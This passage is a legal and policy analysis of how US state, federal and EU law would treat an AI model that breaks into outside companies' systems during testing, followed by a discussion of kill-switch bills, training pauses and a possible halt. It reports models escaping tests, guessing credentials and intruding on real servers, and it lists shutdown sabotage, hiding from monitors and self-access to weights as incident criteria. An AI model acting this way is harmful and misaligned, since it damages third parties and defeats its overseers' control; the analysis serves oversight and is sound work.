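The case is invented but realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all had similar incidents, and Soares reports that Google disclosed another on 18 September 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model had found information online, guessed credentials and entered the systems of three real companies.

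### Whether the laws cover an unreleased model

SB 53 covers the model from the start of training. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so the developer could hand the model to an outside testing firm without having to publish a release report. The developer's safety framework would still have to cover internal use.

New York copied most of these definitions but added a limit. The amended RAISE Act, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If some of the engineers who built the model work in a New York office, the act covers it. If they all work in California, New York could argue that the model was "operating" in the state when it entered a server there. That reading is possible,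 but a developer would certainly contest it.

No federal statute covers the model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares Chinese, European and American rules for severe AI incidents, and the only American rules it describes are state laws.

In Europe, it is disputed whether the AI Act applies to a model that has not been released. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists research, development and prototyping before release among the exemptions from the Act, although Commission officials have argued that the Act can apply once a model escapes. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The question matters here because OpenAI's technical report found that an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed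 role" in the Hugging Face attack.

A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the Commission some support for requiring a report on an incident that happens before a model's release. Under the recital, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But a provider is a company that puts a model on the market, so the recital supports the Commission most if this developer planned to sell the model in Europe.

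### Whether the developer has to report the break-in

The model's conduct fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost exactly. But a break-in is reportable on that ground only if a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion of property damage, has materialised.

"Property" includes intangible property, so the copied files could count towards the $1 billion threshold, but a fall in the value of the victim's shares could not. Repairs costing $3 million are 0.3 percent of the threshold.

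The state could argue for a looser reading, in which any harm is reportable if it came from an event that might have caused a catastrophe. This would cover many more break-ins. However, a risk of 50 deaths normally "materialises" when the deaths occur, not when something less serious happens.

The other parts of the definition don't help much either. The developer has lost control of the model, but that is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to the theft of a model's weights, so the developer wouldn't have to report under that clause even if the model had copied itself onto the victim's servers. The whistleblower part of SB 53 also counts stolen weights that lead to property damage. Because legislators included property damage there but left it out of the reporting duty, a court would find it hard to read it into that duty.

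The remaining clause, on deception, might have applied if the model had hidden its escape by disabling the developer's monitoring. On the facts given, the model stole passwords from others and did not deceive its developer, so California law probably does not require the developer to report the break-in.

The answer is the same in New York because the definition is identical. But New York's new office could try to close the gap by rule, because the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. That wording is broad enough that the office might win if a developer challenged a rule on escapes that hurt nobody.

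A developer can violate both laws even if the break-in isn't reportable. If it promised in its published framework to run hacking tests without internet access, but ran them with access, either attorney general could sue it for failing to follow the framework. Both laws also let members of the public, including the victim, report the incident, but the state offices may choose not to review those reports.

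#### The European definition

As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers most of the harms for which the Code sets deadlines, including breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious harm to property. The definition does not list cyberattacks, so the developer has to look at what the attack led to. The Commission's best argument is probably that the model copied the details of European users, because the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. It could also argue that $3 million of repairs is serious harm to property, but the Act gives no figure.

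Without the personal data, the case would be less clear. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's models and found no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office anyway. A more reluctant company could have argued that none of the listed harms had occurred and that, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out, the definition covers only harm that has already happened.

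Another difficulty is that the definition refers to an AI "system", while the reporting duty for frontier developers concerns a "model". This may not matter for an agent, because Nannini and colleagues classify an agent, a model equipped with tools and able to carry out a plan, as a system. Here, the same company built both the model and the system. There is also a lack of guidance, because the European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on serious incidents cover only high-risk systems and leave out the separate duty for frontier models.

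The Code of Practice partly settles this for signatories, because it sets a deadline specifically for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory would find it awkward to claim that a cyberattack by its own model was not the kind of event it had promised to report. So the developer probably has to report the break-in to the AI Office if the AI Act covers the model at all.

### Who would hear about it, and when

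Suppose the developer discovers the break-in on Monday 4 January and the event is reportable in New York, California and the EU. The developer must report it to the office in New York's Department of Financial Services by Thursday 7 January, to the AI Office by Saturday 9 January under the Code's five-day limit for cyberattacks, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday 19 January. No federal law requires a report.

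All of these periods depend on what the developer knows, which is a serious weakness. In New York, the 72 hours also start when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't extend the deadline by putting off a formal decision. But a developer with poor monitoring may not learn of an incident for months.

The EU makes reporting a little easier for companies to accept. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The public may see very little in either the EU or the US. New York and California both exempt the reports from their public-records laws, and New York's office will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2028.

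The company whose systems the model entered may also have to report the attack. EU data-protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. European officials could therefore learn of the attack from the victim before the developer reports it.

### What the authorities could order

California's attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer had broken its own framework, but he would have to use general state law, as in his case against OpenAI, to make the company change how it runs its tests.

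New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This is closer to registration than to a licence. The statement mainly identifies the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the act gives the office no express power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

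Federal officials could investigate, and the Commerce Department could send the developer a letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline. For an unreleased model, such a letter would mainly affect foreign employees and any foreign testers.

The Commission could demand documents and access to the model. According to Stan, this power extends to evaluations before a model's release in the region, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models. If the Commission found a serious risk, it could require the developer to reduce that risk. Its strongest order, to withdraw a model from the market, would have no effect here because the model isn't on the market.

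### If the developer had already released the model

If the developer had released the model, California would have required it to publish a report with its risk assessments. But the definition of a reportable incident is the same for released and unreleased models, so a break-in that injured nobody would still fall outside it. Release doesn't change New York's definition either, though the developer could no longer dispute that the act covered a model it had made available to New Yorkers.

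Releasing the model in the EU would remove the biggest doubt about whether the AI Act applies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. After that, the developer can't rely on the exemption for work done before release. It would probably have five days to report the attack, and the Commission could restrict the model or order its recall. If the developer had released the model only in the United States, it could still argue that the Act didn't apply.

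Federal officials would also have more options. They could interrupt sales with an export-control letter, and the FTC could compare the company's safety claims with what happened. Federal law would still not require the company to report the incident.

### If the model was still in training and nothing had happened

Even without an incident, the EU's AI Office could learn of the model before training had finished, if the developer intended to sell it in Europe. Steptoe advises developers to estimate the total computation before they start a large training run, and to notify the Commission if the estimate meets the EU's threshold. The developer in this case would use 30 times that much computation.

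California officials might not learn that a training run had begun, because SB 53 doesn't require notice of it. New York officials would know who the developer was from its disclosure statement. The office may ask for more information in that statement, but the act doesn't list planned models among its contents. The federal review is voluntary.

None of these laws gives an official an express power to stop the training run.

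| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the unreleased model? | Yes | Yes, if developed or operating partly in New York | No frontier statute | Disputed |
| Is the break-in reportable? | Probably not | Probably not | No duty to report | Probably, if the Act applies |
| Recipient and deadline for a reportable incident | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | None | AI Office, 5 days for a cyberattack under the Code |
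| Main orders available | Penalties | Penalties; possible new reporting rules | Export licence requirement; FTC demands and orders | Information, access, risk reduction |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None for failing to report | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| If already released | Still probably not reportable | Still probably not reportable, but clearly covered | More scope for export controls and FTC action | Clearly covered if released in the EU; recall possible |
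| If still in training, no incident | Framework; summaries of internal-use assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Voluntary review | Notice to the Commission if meant for the EU |

### The fines for a developer with $20 billion of turnover

The Commission's maximum fine would be 3 percent of the developer's $20 billion turnover, or $600 million. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of turnover. The state's attorney general would have to prove 600 separate violations, and win the maximum for each, to match the Commission's fine. New York's maximum for a later violation is $3 million, or 0.015 percent of turnover.

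The AI Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3 percent of global turnover. Some reports give higher figures for Europe. The Indian Express mentioned fines of up to 7 percent, which would be $1.4 billion in this case, but that rate is for practices the Act bans outright.

These calculations use turnover, the revenue a company received over a year. AI companies more often announce a "run rate", which multiplies recent revenue, usually from a single month, up to a full year. A company that grew quickly could have earned $20 billion in 2026, including $2.5 billion in December. Its run rate would be $30 billion, and using that figure would put the maximum EU fine at $900 million instead of $600 million. SB 53 also uses past revenue, so a start-up with a run rate of $1 billion isn't a large developer in California if its revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500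 million.

The maximum is also a poor guide to the likely fine. Both state laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, and the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement and keep the fine proportionate. No authority has yet fined a frontier developer under any of the three laws, so the best evidence comes from other cases.

The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Christoph's estimate for the AI Act implies that Alphabet's turnover is above €300 billion, so the maximum fine would have been over €30 billion, and the actual fine was less than 3 percent of that. The same proportion of $600 million would be under $18 million. One case under a different law is a weak basis for a forecast, and a developer that ignored an order might pay far more. But $18 million is still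 18 times the most California could obtain for one violation.

### Breadth, speed and physical jurisdiction

The AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It covers smaller training runs, its definition of a serious incident doesn't require deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and it lets officials examine a model and take it off the market. Its one large gap is unreleased models, which both states' laws cover more clearly.

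New York has the shortest general deadline for reports, but it does not apply when the definition excludes the event. In this case, the Code's five days would probably be the shortest applicable deadline. The federal government has been by far the fastest at issuing orders that take effect, since Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day it received Lutnick's letter. The EU's interim measures might work almost as fast, but the Commission has never used them against a frontier model.

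American authorities, and in this case California's especially, have the advantage of physical jurisdiction. The state can subpoena the engineers who ran the test, and a local judge can order the company to change its test environments and punish it for contempt if it refuses. Federal agents can search the building with a warrant. If the developer refused to give the Commission access to the model, the Commission could only fine it or shut it out of the European market. The Commission could collect a fine from the company's European business, but American courts have traditionally declined to collect penalties for foreign governments.

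The Commission would therefore be the greatest threat to a developer that had released the model in Europe. If the developer had never released the model and it had escaped from the laboratory, a court order in California would be the greater threat, even though SB 53 probably wouldn't have required the company to report the escape to the state.

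## Whether frontier development can still be restrained in the United States

Frontier developers can slow down, and some did in 2026. Whether the government can make them slow down is mostly up to Congress, because existing law lets federal officials interrupt the sale of a model but gives them no clear way to stop a company from training one.

Restraint has four degrees: delaying a release, shutting down a system already in use, setting conditions on training, and halting frontier development. The closer a measure comes to a general halt, the more new law it needs and the less experience there is to suggest it would work.

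### Delaying a release

The Fable 5 directive showed that officials can take a model off the market with an export law, at least while developers can't check their customers' nationality. A dependable power to delay releases would need a statute that makes developers submit models for testing and lets an official postpone the release of any that fail.

In June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority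 to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Developers have shown that they can withstand some delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is sceptical of his motives, quotes the remark. Anthropic still listed its shares in November, so the delay evidently didn't ruin it.

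But delaying a release would not have stopped OpenAI's prototype, because it does nothing about a model's use inside the company.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can shut the model down quickly, as Anthropic did with two models in one night. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require large companies to keep that ability and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

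The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies only if the operator also offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt every new model at first, because a new model earned nothing the year before. DHS would update the definitions every year and might be able to correct this by counting a company's models together.

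DHS could issue an order only after deciding, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Four kinds of event would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
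- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

This is much broader than California's definition of a reportable incident, because three of the four events require no injury or damage. But the bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the best-known break-ins of 2026 all began in tests. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack for this reason, and because the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released.

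DHS could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the models had left their test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's live servers are not one. OpenAI could reply that the models were still trying to solve the test, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing". Even if DHS won that argument, the bill would still not cover the prototype, because OpenAI never offered it to anyone. Congress could close most of this gap by covering any incident that affects computers outside the test and any model a large developer operates.

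An order could require a company to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the whole system down. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if DHS didn't answer within five days. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

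The "AI Kill Switch" bill would have little effect on the pace of development. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu says, "We don't slow down how they build their models." He also says the bill doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a rival bill that would give control of the kill switch to the companies, not the government. In September he planned to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it (Mark, 2026, *AI kill switch bill is dead*). Lieu's bill is still pending despite that headline, and he wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January.

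### Conditions on training

A condition on training would require a developer to meet some standard before starting or continuing a training run, or before using the resulting model to build a successor. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could suspend training, but only after officials found an imminent catastrophic risk. Other proposals would set conditions in advance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would give people time to study each model before using it to build the next. Amodei presents his principles as a minimum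 and opposes broad preemption of state law, as thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a licence. They wrote that progress beyond successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a stricter bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards existed. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

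Anthropic has imposed two delays on itself. It postponed pretraining its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says it did this to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay (statement reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026)). It has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, which exempts safety research and which Amodei says could grow over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

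Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would reach a critical level of capability after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

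Outsiders also can't easily check these commitments. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real.

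Congress could make such conditions easier to verify by requiring developers to admit outside evaluators. Amodei's September plan would give evaluators access to a company's training processes similar to that of employees, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. The start of a pretraining run should be the easiest to confirm, because it takes a huge number of chips and a cloud company can see when its customer begins using them. A ban on using one model to improve another would be harder to police, since a researcher could break it with an ordinary request for code.

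### A general halt

In September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would have cabinet rank, according to Sanders's office.

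The length of the pause would depend on the agency. An administration that disliked the pause could set up a weak regulator quickly and let training resume, while a cautious one could take years.

Depending on how the bill combines its criteria for superintelligence, the ban could cover products now on sale as well as future systems. The sponsors' summary includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would say current models already do. Crowell & Moring's list of the bill's criteria includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured computer systems without permission, and existing models have done both.

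Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can declare one. Even a presidential declaration would do little to halt development, because existing emergency powers concern foreign transactions. A halt would therefore need a statute, which would have to survive the First Amendment objections that Mark and Scher describe.

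Supporters of a halt want it for different reasons. The campaign group Irreplaceable, which models itself on the nuclear-freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to stop all frontier development to give Congress time to write good laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland believes safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

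Experience can't settle this disagreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. A leading developer can therefore stop for a while, but this is little evidence of whether every developer could stop for years. A halt would be easier to enforce at first because the industry is concentrated, so a government with the legal power would have to watch only a handful of companies and their cloud suppliers. A long halt would be harder to enforce if researchers found ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

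### Why the companies' own pauses may not last

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The statement is good evidence that the signatories, who know better than almost anyone what slowing down would involve, consider it possible. But they asked for the means to slow down later, and the statement did not commit their employers to anything.

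By September Amodei wanted to slow frontier development immediately. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how agents can go beyond their task. He warned that more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier.

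Competition makes it difficult for any one company to hold back alone. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay can use up much of a company's lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), but no company will pause if they all wait for that assurance.

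Investors could add to the pressure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approve of slowing down.

The delay has also had little effect on Anthropic's product releases so far. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. January will be a harder test, because Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if the company isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. That promise will be hard to keep if a rival has pulled ahead.

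### The antitrust risk of slowing down together

The companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down at the same time, but antitrust law might prevent a coordinated, verified pause (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to postpone their next models, a customer could claim that they had conspired to limit output. Courts rule the most obvious agreements of this kind illegal without weighing their benefits. A successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses, and the government can bring criminal charges.

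Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust law than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the argument assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. A laboratory that said it had to stop competing because competition made AI dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

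The companies have safer options. Each can pause on its own, or they can jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development, because courts protect joint lobbying even when the resulting law would reduce competition. They could probably also agree on a common security test, as long as each company still chose when to train and release its models, but such an agreement would leave most of the pressure to race in place.

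Congress could remove the antitrust risk by exempting an approved pacing agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. But the administration would have to choose to use the Act and argue that slower AI development served national defence. Developers' lawyers are unlikely to approve an informal understanding because lawsuits over alleged coordination have already been filed.

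### Whether slowing down would let China win

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump argues that AI will decide which country leads economically and militarily, and that China won't stop just because America does. He also thinks the industry helps drive the American stock market. Amodei partly agrees with Trump, since he says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

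The strength of the argument depends on the length of the delay. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, and Prabhakar and colleagues cite even shorter estimates. A shutdown switch or a few weeks of testing before release would hardly affect a lead of that size. A halt of several years would probably end it, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

The United States can slow Chinese companies by restricting chips, which is why Amodei combines pacing with tighter export controls and better protection against the theft of models. The administration's record on chips doesn't fit its argument about the race very well. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If each was about as powerful as an H100, that is half the computing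 power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. An administration that thinks a few months' lead could be decisive has a strong reason not to approve such sales, though supporters say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

China's cooperation would make a long slowdown more realistic, but there is little sign of it. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. His plan does require the United States to stay ahead, which gives China little reason to join. In September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, and the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. These could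 help each government understand the other's accidents, but neither has publicly agreed to limit development.

### Relocation, open-weight models and lost benefits

Opponents also warn that American developers would move their training abroad. Relocation would be a serious problem for a state, because a company could move a training run from California to Texas without losing much. Leaving the reach of the federal government is far harder, because the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host a prohibited training run in any country. A developer that left would also need a new site with enough electricity.

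Chinese developers have worked around such controls by renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centers. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule addressing this loophole. It is too early to tell whether the rule works. The episode suggests that federal officials can pursue training that moves abroad, though they may be slow.

Open-weight models are harder to restrain. On 1 December Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters that customers can modify and run on their own hardware. An order to Amazon cannot shut down copies that people have already downloaded. Lieu calls this "a difficult problem", because users can change a downloaded model however they like.

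This is a good objection to relying on kill switches. It is a much weaker objection to conditions on training, because an American regulator could examine a model before its developer published the weights. The regulator could not examine Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 before release. An earlier Kimi model had already found the same software flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests.

A slowdown would also delay whatever good AI can do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths. But his forecast is uncertain, and the harm depends on the type of restraint. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models while the next one waited for approval, whereas a halt of several years would deny them many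 improvements.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is more worried about the regulators. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. The Fable 5 episode supports his complaint, because Lutnick restricted the model without giving reasons. Judicial review, which both the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills provide, would be at least a partial safeguard. Le Pogam also thinks that frontier rules let established companies keep out competitors. The bills' revenue and spending tests exempt most start-ups, but a start-up that grew large enough to challenge OpenAI would have to follow rules its older rivals had helped to shape.

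### The votes after November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. When the new Congress meets in January, they will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they will need some to end a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by prolonging debate. If Trump vetoes the bill, two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber can override him.

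| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill, which isn't certain. Democrats have several competing proposals, and lawmakers haven't agreed whether a federal law should preempt state laws.

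A modest bill looks able to win four Republican senators. Kennedy has his own kill-switch proposal, and Josh Hawley of Missouri is working with a Democrat on a bill to make AI companies liable for hacking by their agents. Eleven would be a quarter of all Republican senators, and they would have to defy a president of their own party. Almost all Republican senators did so in 2025, when they helped reject the moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate also voted 73 to 25 in November 2026 to advance a bill on federal permits and the energy costs of data centers. But neither measure would have slowed frontier development, so these votes are weak evidence that senators would override a veto to slow it.

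Public opinion gives some reason to try to restrain frontier development. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans think AI has been developing "too fast". In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites two more polls, one by Gallup in which 70 percent opposed the construction of AI data centers in their area, and one by Politico in which about two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

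These answers show that people are worried, but not how many would support a halt. A person can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a law that might let China catch up. The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so some voters may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills.

The Kill Switch Act has the best prospects of the bills that would create new federal powers, because it has a Republican co-sponsor and wouldn't slow training. Lieu says Congress could pass it before January, and he will have more influence after that as chair of the House Democratic caucus. But Kennedy thought in September that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI bill this year. Democrats could also add a restriction to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defense bill, so that he would have to veto the whole bill to block the restriction. Leaders of both parties in the House already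 support using this year's defense bill to limit chip exports to China.

The new majorities can investigate without Trump's consent. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena developers' records of incidents and question their executives in public. This might persuade a company to delay a model, but the chairs can't order it to. Unless Trump changes his mind or enough Republicans vote to override his veto, a federal law that limits training will have to wait until his term ends in January 2029.
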